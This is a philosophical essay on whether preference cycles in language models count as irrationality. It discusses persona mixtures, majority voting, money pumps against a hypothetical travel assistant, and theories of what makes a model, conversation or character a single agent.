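Two experiments by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggest how to tell a lapse from a missing ability. In one, people had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250, and the correct one is 40,320. The time limit explains the error well enough that it hardly counts against anyone's rationality. In the other, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with discrimination, and 89 per cent of those without statistical training thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The philosopher Stephen Stich reports in *Is Man a Rational Animal?* that 85 per cent of a group of Stanford graduate students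 in decision science made the same mistake. Because people made it despite training and time to think, it looks more like a missing ability than a lapse.

By this test, the first-token answers that Wasson and colleagues collected resemble the five-second estimates, because the models had no chance to reason. If a model ranks the same options coherently when it can reason about them all together, it has the ability, and its instant answers were performance errors. If it still cycles, a capacity failure is more likely.

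In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never reveal a failure in normal people's capacity to reason. He pointed out that the students who do so badly in psychologists' experiments go on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Stich (1985) sets out Cohen's main argument in three steps in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*

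1. We find out what good reasoning is by building the simplest theory that fits people's intuitions about particular inferences.
2. We find out what abilities people have by fitting a theory to the same intuitions in the same way.
3. The two theories must therefore match, so people's mistakes can only be performance errors.

Stich replied that people's reasoning abilities probably differ, as their grammars do. Cohen's method would then give several standards of good reasoning and no way to choose between them. This doesn't matter for grammar, because nobody thinks French is more correct than Chinese. But Stich argued that if a stupid inference follows from someone's rules of reasoning, the rules are stupid too.

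Even if Cohen was right about people, his argument wouldn't show that a language model is rational. The case for transitivity rests on human intuitions, so a model's abilities may not conform to it. If we instead judged each model by its own stable answers, any cycle it reliably repeated would count as rational.

### Faulty personas

A coherent ranking can still be a bad one. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings that put Denver third among US cities are coherent but wrong. If a persona supplies a ranking like that, the developer should correct the persona or train it away. Showing that the persona is at fault requires an outside standard, such as a census. No such standard exists for ranking crash victims, so someone would have to argue that no acceptable character would rank people that way.

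If a developer deletes the persona that considers the old woman most expendable, the cycle will disappear, but that isn't evidence that this persona was the source of the error. A majority cycle needs all three rankings, so deleting either of the other personas would also have removed it.

### A majority vote that works as designed

If each persona is coherent, the error may be in how the model combines their choices. Suppose the personas' separate choices and weights predict that the model will pick A over B with probability 0.68, but it does so with probability 0.4. An error in applying the combining rule would explain the gap, and the developer should look for a bug.

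Majority voting picks the option that more voters prefer in each pair, and it did so in all three pairs. So if the prediction is correct, the cycle is not a performance error of the rule. Similarly, an accurate opinion poll can find a majority cycle in the population.

The cycle may still reveal a capacity failure of the system. Each persona can rank all three options or pick the best one, but counting their votes pair by pair doesn't give the system this ability, so it fails a user who needs either. Wasson and colleagues imagine a model that chooses military targets and justifies every choice in a morally acceptable way, although the choices form a cycle. They conclude that the model can't have been picking the target whose attack does the lesser moral wrong. That is right about the system, but if the cycle came from combining personas, each persona might have weighed the wrongs properly.

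If this diagnosis is right, the fix is a combining rule that avoids cycles, such as a weighted sum. A developer can't easily change how a network combines personas within a single token, but they could apply the new rule outside the model by prompting each persona separately and adding up their scores. This takes several times as many queries, and someone has to decide how to scale the scores.

### Prompts that switch personas

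The question "A or B?" might bring out one persona and "C or A?" another. Each persona would then be coherent and no vote would combine them, so the fault would be that the wording decides which persona answers. Strong cycles point towards this explanation, since a fixed mixture can't produce them. It would gain support if paraphrasing the questions changed the model's choices, and if fixing the persona removed the effect.

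*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a reason to treat letting a question's language or format affect the answer as a mistake, even though training encourages it. In the training text, the author chooses the language and format, so they can help a model predict what that author would say next. After deployment, users can put a question in any format they like, and their choice is not evidence of the right answer, so a model that still relies on it is less reliable.

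*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that several models made coherent choices about the economic content of their options but also reacted to features of the presentation that make no economic difference. The main failures of this kind were not fixed properties of the base model, so developers may be able to remove them without retraining from scratch. They could train the model to give the same answer to different phrasings of a question, or use a system prompt to keep it in one persona.

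But not every change of ranking is a fault. Wasson and colleagues leave it to experts on morality to decide whether a model's priorities should shift as violations become more severe. They are much less tolerant of changes caused by reordering the options. A developer has to decide which differences are irrelevant before training a model to ignore them.

### Training that left several rankings in place

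If post-training is supposed to produce a single Assistant, three surviving rankings suggest that it is incomplete. A developer could check by comparing saved copies of the model from different stages of training. If the minority rankings fade as training continues, more of the same training might remove them. But if the human raters' majority preferences form the cycle, more training on their judgements would reinforce it.

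Another option is to penalise incoherence directly, which is what *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes. It uses the idea of a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. The paper measures how exploitable a model's probabilities are by the largest sure profit that a bookmaker could make from a total stake of 1. This profit equals the distance from the model's probabilities q to the nearest coherent set μ, where distance means the largest gap on any single probability:

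exploitability = the smallest value, over all coherent μ, of maxᵢ |qᵢ − μᵢ|.

The formula can be applied to preference cycles by treating each choice probability as the price of a bet on a ranking drawn from a fixed mixture. A bet on "A over B" pays 1 if the ranking puts A above B, and the bets on "B over C" and "C over A" work the same way. If the model makes each of these three choices with probability 0.9, it pays 2.7 for the three bets. At most two of them can win under any one ranking, so the bookmaker makes at least 0.7, or about 0.23 per bet. If each probability is 0.6, the model pays 1.8 and could get back 2, so the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit and the penalty is zero.

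Training against this measure would therefore weaken strong cycles without removing weak ones. Greedy decoding would then turn each remaining 0.6 probability back into a certainty. The paper also predicts that training won't help with patterns of incoherence more complex than those it covered. The earlier six-option example might be such a pattern, since every triple passes the test but no mixture fits all six options together.

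The developer may also have wanted several rankings. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument by Haas and colleagues that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments, and a mixture of rankings would be one way to do that. Wasson and colleagues suggest that the goal may instead be one ranking, applied consistently, for high-stakes work governed by a protocol. The same three personas could therefore be a training failure in a hospital's triage system and a success in a general chatbot, although the chatbot's users might still object to the cycle.

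### Answers that nobody should have pooled

The cycle may also be an artifact of the analysis. Averaging over wordings or presentation orders can create a cycle that doesn't appear in any single condition. If each condition is coherent when tested alone, the researcher should change the analysis, not the model.

But companies pool answers too. A firm that compares job applicants using several prompt templates and adds up the results will get the pooled cycle. The developer might reasonably say that the model is fine, but the firm still couldn't use the results to decide whom to hire.

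### Charging a committee for what it already has

We can use a money pump to criticise a committee's cyclic preferences without deciding whether such preferences are always irrational, because the criticism relies only on the members' own preferences.

In an example from Gustafsson, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap around a cycle of three contracts. The same scheme works on the hiring committee. Suppose the committee has hired A, and an agency charges 1 to replace one candidate with another. The fee comes from a shared budget, and every member counts all of it as a loss. Each place in a member's ranking is worth 2 to that member.

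| | A, no fees | C, 1 paid | B, 2 paid | A, 3 paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 (ABC) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Voter 2 (BCA) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Voter 3 (CAB) | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

Each replacement makes two members better off by 1, so it passes by two votes to one. Each time, the outvoted member loses 5, but a majority vote doesn't measure the size of the loss. At the end the committee has A again, and every member is 3 worse off than at the start. Each member voted for two of the three replacements, but none would have voted for the whole series.

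The members therefore all have the same complaint about the combining rule. If each had a veto, voter 1 would block the first replacement and the committee would keep A. If they added their utilities, the candidates would tie, so no replacement would be worth a fee.

### A pump that works despite foresight

A committee that knew about all three offers in advance could escape this pump. Voters 2 and 3 would see that accepting B leads back to A at a total cost of 3. Both prefer to stop at C, so the committee would pay one fee and refuse the next offer.

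Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" works even on people who look ahead. In the committee's case, it is a series of up to three offers that stops as soon as the members accept one. The members know all the offers in advance.

1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Replace A with B for free.
3. Replace A with C for free.

The members reason backwards from the last offer. The committee would accept C, because voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Refusing B therefore means getting C, and voters 1 and 2 prefer B, so the committee would accept B. Refusing to pay at the start therefore means getting B. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B even after the fee, so the committee pays 1 to keep the candidate it already has. All three members would rather keep A for free than pay for it, but they can't trust the majority to refuse the later offers.

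Some other pumps against agents with foresight assume that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider this implausible in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Their Upfront Money Pump doesn't need the assumption, because the choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the series at once. With a committee, the pump does require the members to know one another's rankings, which isn't an issue for a single person.

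Apparent money pumps against groups can be misleading. In *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2009) constructed bets that seem to guarantee a loss for three rational players who trust one another's rationality. They showed that the loss is an illusion that comes from treating the odds a player offers as that player's degree of belief. Their *Bets on hats* (2011) discusses the same puzzle, in which the players have different information and decide independently.

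The hiring committee avoids this problem because its members see the same offers and the example specifies their preferences. But experiments on language models could have a similar one. Chawla, Wasson and their colleagues asked models to choose between options, not to pay for swaps. A model that picks C over A when asked might still refuse to pay to swap A for C.

### Which replies hold for a deployed model?

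Suppose a travel assistant can change a user's hotel booking for a $20 fee. Its answers come from three personas that rank hotels A, B and C the same way the committee ranks its candidates.

The personas may care only about the hotels and not the fees. In that case, none of them is worse off after three changes, so they have no unanimous complaint. This could be true of some deployed models, since a persona's ranking of hotels doesn't show how it values money. It is less plausible for an assistant that developers have trained to look after its user's interests. A researcher could check by asking each persona to choose between hotel A with no fees and hotel A with $60 in fees.

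The personas may also not last from one trade to the next, in which case no persona needs to have lived through the whole loss. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a question on the forum LessWrong, objects that such arguments rely on very unrealistic assumptions. But a model that receives each offer in a new conversation does lack memory of earlier trades, and this makes it easier to exploit because it can't tell that it has already paid twice. Still, the same three rankings are available in every new conversation, and if they count fees at all, each of them puts the starting point above the result.

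Foresight doesn't protect a model from the Upfront Money Pump if it combines its personas by majority vote at each step. But many deployed models won't know which offers are coming. Gustafsson argues that losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality, so a loss spread over separate conversations doesn't prove that the model's preferences are at fault. A fair test would require the user or developer to tell the model about all the offers in advance. It would also be sensible to fix the problem by giving the model a record of past and upcoming trades.

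Sampling slows the pump but doesn't stop it. If the assistant draws one of the three personas at random for each offer, it accepts each swap with probability two-thirds. A seller who repeats every offer until the assistant accepts needs 4.5 offers on average to complete the cycle. The seller can also profit without a preference cycle. If the assistant follows ABC 60 per cent of the time and CBA otherwise, it will sometimes pay to swap A for C and later pay to swap back. Greedy decoding would prevent this because it always follows ABC.

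In most deployments the user bears the loss, because the model has no money of its own. This is a fair defence against the charge that the model is irrational by its own standards, but it doesn't help the user, who supplied none of the three rankings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* points out that letting a model make allocation decisions also gives authority to the model's preferences. A user who has paid $60 in fees to end up back at the original hotel has reason to complain, whichever part of the system is to blame. The developer could prevent a repeat by setting a spending limit or asking for the user's approval before a second change.

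## Is any agent being criticized?

Calling the travel assistant irrational is a stronger charge than complaining about the fees it ran up, because it requires that some agent be irrational. If you believe it will rain tomorrow and your neighbour believes it won't, one of you is wrong but neither of you is inconsistent. Philosophers usually treat transitivity the same way, as a requirement on a single agent's preferences. So if one agent prefers A to B and another prefers C to A, the cycle may not violate any requirement.

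### Buchanan's objection to Arrow

Economists had this argument in the 1950s about societies rather than language models. Arrow required a society's preferences to be complete and transitive, and called this "collective rationality". In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), James Buchanan objected that a society isn't an organism with ends of its own, so we can't demand rationality of it. *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of the 1962 book he wrote with Gordon Tullock, describes group decisions as the results of combining people's separate choices under agreed rules. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason to expect or want these results to be orderly.

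Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, every decision is provisional, so no majority can impose its will permanently. Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, calls this a confusion, because Arrow's ranking covers only the options open today, and a society with a coherent ranking can still choose differently later.

Arrow answered Buchanan in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He wrote that he had used "collective rationality" to mean only that the choices resulting from people's rankings should themselves form a ranking. We can check whether they do without assuming that society is an organism. Likewise, researchers can find a cycle in a model's answers even if the model has no mind.

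Arrow also gave a reason to mind a cycle, which that reply doesn't provide. Without collective rationality, the outcome depends on the path taken to reach it, as the hiring committee's did, and nothing in the members' rankings favours one path over another. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a group can avoid this dependence without a full ranking, but not if its strict preferences form a cycle.

Arrow's reason doesn't require the committee to be an agent. It gives the members and the candidates grounds to object to the procedure. The members can also object that the procedure exposes them to a money pump, which leaves all of them worse off. Buchanan and Tullock could accept this second objection, because they allow that group action can be called rational if it serves goals the members share, and every member wants to avoid pointless fees.

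A firm that uses a language model to choose among three applicants can object if the model's choices cycle, whatever kind of thing the model is, just as it could object to a faulty set of scales. But to say that an agent has incoherent preferences, we need to know what makes something a single agent.

### What makes something one agent?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent, but only if it organizes itself to be consistent. Majority voting alone doesn't ensure consistency, because of a problem they call the "discursive dilemma". Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which he does if and only if he had a valid contract and broke it.

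| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Owes damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he owes nothing. The court could let the votes on the first two questions settle the third, or it could notice the contradiction and reconsider. Either way, it has to accept at least one judgement that most of its members reject, unless some of them change their minds. List and Pettit think that groups become agents by reliably resolving such contradictions, so on their view a crowd that votes on each question and ignores the contradictions is not an agent.

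On this account, we can't tell from a cycle alone whether an agent has gone wrong. We also need to know whether the system has any way of noticing and correcting inconsistencies. If it does, an uncorrected cycle is a failure by an agent; otherwise, it is only a tally of separate choices.

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane argues that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity, which means resolving contradictions, ranking conflicting preferences and acting on the result. So several people who run a joint project this way can form one agent, and a human being whose projects never have to fit together can contain more than one. An agent can fall short of this unity and still be an agent, as long as it is committed to it.

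In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), Christine Korsgaard argues that practical demands force you to act as one agent, and so make you one, whatever your mind is made of. You have one body, so if part of you wants to turn left and part wants to turn right, you can still only go one way. You also have one life, and most things worth doing take time, so you have to cooperate with the person you will be next week.

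Donald Davidson divided the mind into parts, but he didn't think this excused anyone. *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982) describes a man who throws a fallen branch off a park path into a hedge. On the tram home he worries that the branch might stick out and hurt someone, so he gets off and goes back to return it to the path. Davidson supposes that the man does this even though he thinks that, all things considered, he should stay on the tram. His wish to move the branch makes him set aside his own principle of acting on his best judgement, but it gives him no reason to reject that principle.

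Davidson thought that a mental state could act as a cause in this way, without being a reason, only if the mind has partly separate parts. This often happens between two people. If I grow a beautiful flower to lure you into my garden, my wish causes you to want to come in, but it isn't your reason. Yet the parts of a mind overlap and share most of their beliefs, and the man on the tram is still one person acting against his own judgement. So Davidson would not exempt a cycling model from criticism just because each of its parts is coherent.

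With a language model, it isn't obvious what the agent is. Candidates include the trained network, a single conversation, the Assistant character, and the product a company sells.

### The trained network

The experiments on preference cycles mostly describe the trained network, because researchers pool its answers from many separate conversations. But the network is a poor candidate for an agent. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to something tied to a conversation, not to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), list his reasons for rejecting the model: it is an abstract mathematical function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one set of beliefs and desires.

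Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) similarly distinguishes the bare network, which continues sequences of words, from the dialogue system built around it. Shanahan says the idea of the whole system having beliefs at least makes sense.

The network also fails the other tests. It can serve thousands of users at once, so nothing like Korsgaard's single body forces it to reconcile its answers to different users. Its weights normally stay the same between questions, so it can't notice that its third answer clashes with the first two. Training it with a penalty for incoherence would remove some inconsistencies, but the developers would be the ones noticing and correcting them.

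A weak cycle that appears only in totals across conversations is therefore no reason to criticize any agent here. A strong one can still refute the claim that a utility function describes the network's choices, but that doesn't by itself show that the network has broken a rule.

This verdict could change as training improves. Beckmann and Butlin point out that if post-training removed every persona except the Assistant, it would again make sense to identify one mind with each model. Any preference cycle that remained would then be a stronger criticism of the network than it is now.

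### A single conversation

Chalmers's own candidate is the "thread", which lasts for one conversation even if the company runs different parts of it on different machines. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an Amazon shopping cart. No single computer holds the cart, but it is real and keeps its contents while you shop. Chalmers credits threads with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether threads have minds in the full sense.

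Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman reach a similar view in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They start from interpretationism, which says that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, on this view, beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour and need not match particular inner parts. Finding three personas inside a model would therefore not show three agents. An interpretationist could still count one agent if one set of desires predicted everything said in a conversation.

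If each conversation is a separate agent, most of the experiments can't show that any agent has cyclic preferences. A researcher who asks about three pairs 20 times each, in fresh conversations, has questioned 60 agents about one pair each, and a single choice between two options can't be intransitive.

But preferences are also dispositions. In a conversation where the model picked A over B, it might have picked C over A if the researcher had asked about that pair instead. Suppose every conversation starts with a settled preference on each pair, and the question only reveals it. If the choice probabilities around the cycle are 0.6, every conversation could have a coherent ranking. If they are 0.9, at least 70 per cent of the conversations must have cyclic preferences, by the earlier calculation for mixtures. So the criticism of a strong cycle could apply to individual conversations, even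 if the model answered only one question in each.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that the preferences are settled before the questions are asked. If the question "C or A?" prompts a ranking that "A or B?" would not have, then no single conversation contained all three preferences. Asking all three questions in one conversation avoids this problem. A cycle there shows that the preferences in that conversation are incoherent, provided that they didn't change between questions. The researcher can check for a change by repeating the first question at the end. If the model still picks A over B after picking C over A, a change in preferences is an unlikely explanation for the cycle.

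Jonathan Birch doubts that a conversation is one continuing thing. He argues that, apart from the transcript, too little connects one step of the computation to the next. An agent that lasted for a single step would produce only one token, so it could not be criticized for a cycle. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network stores much more than the transcript. It keeps a record of its internal activity at every token, and later steps draw on this record.

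Beckmann and Butlin tested this with a conversation in which the open-weight model Qwen 3 32B was acting as a character who claims to be conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" each time. They then shifted the model's stored activity for its earlier replies towards the Assistant persona, without changing the transcript. In ten more tries, it called itself a language model every time. They describe the result as preliminary, but this stored activity is a kind of link that separate conversations lack.

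Some products switch models mid-conversation, for instance from a fast model to one that reasons at length. Chalmers counts one thread across the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds, because the new model can't use the old model's stored activity and has to build its own from the transcript. If the fast model picks A over B and B over C, and the reasoning model then picks C over A, the cycle counts against Chalmers's thread but against neither of the two minds that Beckmann and Butlin count.

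The subject of the choices also matters. Goldstein and Lederman describe a chatbot's desires as being helpful, honest and harmless, plus whatever goals the prompt adds. Those desires have little bearing on which of three jokes is funniest, so a cycle among jokes counts little against their account. A cycle among the hotels a model recommends would count more, because a helpful assistant should be able to say which one suits the user. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, allows language models only a limited range of mental states even on a generous reading, which is another reason not to treat every forced choice as a preference.

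### The Assistant character

Marks and colleagues suggest looking at the character. They think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs and goals to a network, but see no problem in attributing them to a character in a story the network generates. According to the persona selection model, the Assistant is such a character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) goes further and argues that these characters really can have minds. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats our talk about chatbots as a kind of make-believe.

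If the Assistant is a fictional character, an inconsistency in what it says may be a flaw in the portrayal rather than in the character. Arthur Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the shoulder in one novel and in the leg in another. Readers take this as Doyle's mistake, not as a sign that Watson was confused about his own body. Similarly, a preference cycle may mean that the network has portrayed a coherent character badly.

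Fiction also leaves many facts about its characters unsettled. Doyle never says how Watson would rank three jokes, and there may be no answer. Shanahan's comparison with 20 questions suggests that a chatbot's character is often unsettled in the same way, so a chatbot forced to choose may make up a preference on the spot. Three answers made up separately can form a cycle even though the character never had a ranking to violate.

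Some cycles would count against the character. Developers often say what the Assistant should value, as Anthropic does in its published constitution for Claude. If that description settles how the Assistant should rank three options, but the model's choices cycle while it stays in character, then either the portrayal has failed or the character is inconsistent. The two are hard to tell apart, but an inconsistent character should give the same answers and defend them with the same reasons however the questions are worded, while a lapse in the portrayal should be intermittent.

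A cycle spread over separate conversations could also count, if the same Assistant appears in all of them. Beckmann and Butlin take this possibility seriously. On one view they consider, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces a particular persona, wherever it appears. They admit that such a mind could believe one thing in one conversation and the opposite in another, because two users told it different things. They compare this to a person whose beliefs change with experience.

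That excuse doesn't cover a typical preference experiment. The conversations are identical except for the pair of options, so the Assistant has no other information in one that it lacks in another. Anyone who thinks the same Assistant speaks in every conversation should therefore count a strong cycle against it, unless the question brought out another persona.

### The deployed product

A product such as the travel assistant combines a network with a system prompt, access to a booking site, spending limits and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. Shanahan thinks additions like these matter. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says that we gradually need less caution in using the word "belief" as a system gains the ability to look things up, run programs or control a robot. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent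 memory might one day legitimize talk of desires and selfhood, narrowing the gap between playing a role and being the real thing.

Korsgaard's argument also applies best to the product. The traveller has one booking and one bank account, and every change the assistant makes affects both. Even if the assistant treats each offer as a separate question, the same traveller pays all the fees. Managing the trip therefore calls for unity across all the choices involved, whether or not they happen in the same conversation.

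A developer can meet List and Pettit's condition by building a product that logs its choices, checks each new one against the log and rejects any that would complete a cycle. Such a product is organized to be consistent, so if a cycle gets through anyway, it has failed by a standard it was built to meet. Without the log and the check, it is closer to the crowd that votes on each question and forgets the last result.

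Rovane's condition is harder to meet, since a program can block cycles without being committed to anything. One partial test is to show the assistant its three choices and ask whether it wants to change any. It is at least behaving like something that cares about unity if it revises one, gives a reason that fits its other choices and keeps to the new answer later, but not if it apologizes and then repeats the cycle.

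If a system steers one traveller to hotel A over B and another to C over A, the two may simply want different things. Even if their requests were identical, the problem would be unequal treatment, not an agent with cyclic preferences. Job applicants who get different results from the same firm would have a stronger complaint about unequal treatment.

The company that sells the product is an agent, or close to one, on any of these accounts. It keeps records, reviews its decisions and can answer for them. A user can therefore hold it responsible for a harmful cycle even if nothing inside the product counts as an agent. But the user can't infer from the cycle that the company's own preferences are incoherent.

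### Could an agent ever be incoherent?

One objection is that if incoherence shows there was no single agent, then no agent could ever be incoherent, and transitivity would be a requirement that nobody could break.

Rovane argues that an agent must be committed to unity but need not achieve it. The statistician Leonard Savage is a good example. He based his theory of rational choice on axioms that included transitivity. When the economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of problems about gambles, Savage's answers violated another of the axioms. Savage decided he had made a mistake and changed one of his answers. He treated the incoherence as his own to fix, which it would not have been if the conflicting answer had come from someone else.

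Davidson thought we can make sense of what someone believes and wants only if most of it is coherent. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), he doubted that we could say clearly what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a without having changed his mind. This sounds like the objection, but he also held that someone can be irrational against a background of reasonable attitudes. A person with one cycle could still be recognisable as having preferences if the rest of their preferences were coherent.

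This works well for isolated cycles, such as the few in the moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected, because the other choices are orderly enough for the cycles to stand out as exceptions. It works less well for a model whose ranking nearly reverses when the options swap places. At some point between these two cases, it stops being useful to say that there is an agent making mistakes, and neither Davidson nor the interpretationists give a number for that point.

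Oddly, a system that is incoherent enough can't be called irrational. But it also can't be trusted, and perhaps has no claim to moral concern. Ajayi and colleagues argue that we can't trust an agent if we can't infer anything about its choice in one situation from its choice in a related one. Chris Register argues that something needs a minimum of coherence in its desires before it can have interests, and so before anyone can benefit or harm it.

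### Would this excuse every inconsistent human?

People could try the same defence. One of May's students might say that no single agent had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and that intelligence, looks and wealth had each been outvoted in one of the three comparisons.

The defence fails because the student, not the criteria, makes the choice and would have to live with the result. Korsgaard's argument shows why it would still fail if the parts were complete personalities. Three personalities taking turns inside one person would share a body, a bank account and a marriage, so they would have to settle on a choice.

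A second reply is that we need evidence for the division other than the inconsistency it is meant to explain. Separate conversations with a model meet this requirement because they share no memory unless the developer adds one, whether or not the model's choices cycle. Nothing comparable divides a student who prefers A to B on one page of a questionnaire from the same student who prefers C to A on the next.

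Personas that combine within a single answer are more like the student's criteria than like separate conversations. They share one output, and none can act on its own ranking. If greedy decoding turns their majority into a cycle within one conversation, each persona may be blameless, but the conversation's choices are still cyclic. Davidson would find coherent parts in one incoherent whole here.

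These replies protect the ordinary criticism of people, though not in every case. Rovane accepts that one human body can contain more than one agent, so on her view some people could use the defence. The defence covers language models only while their conversations are separate, so it no longer applies once a developer gives a model a lasting memory and one long task to manage.
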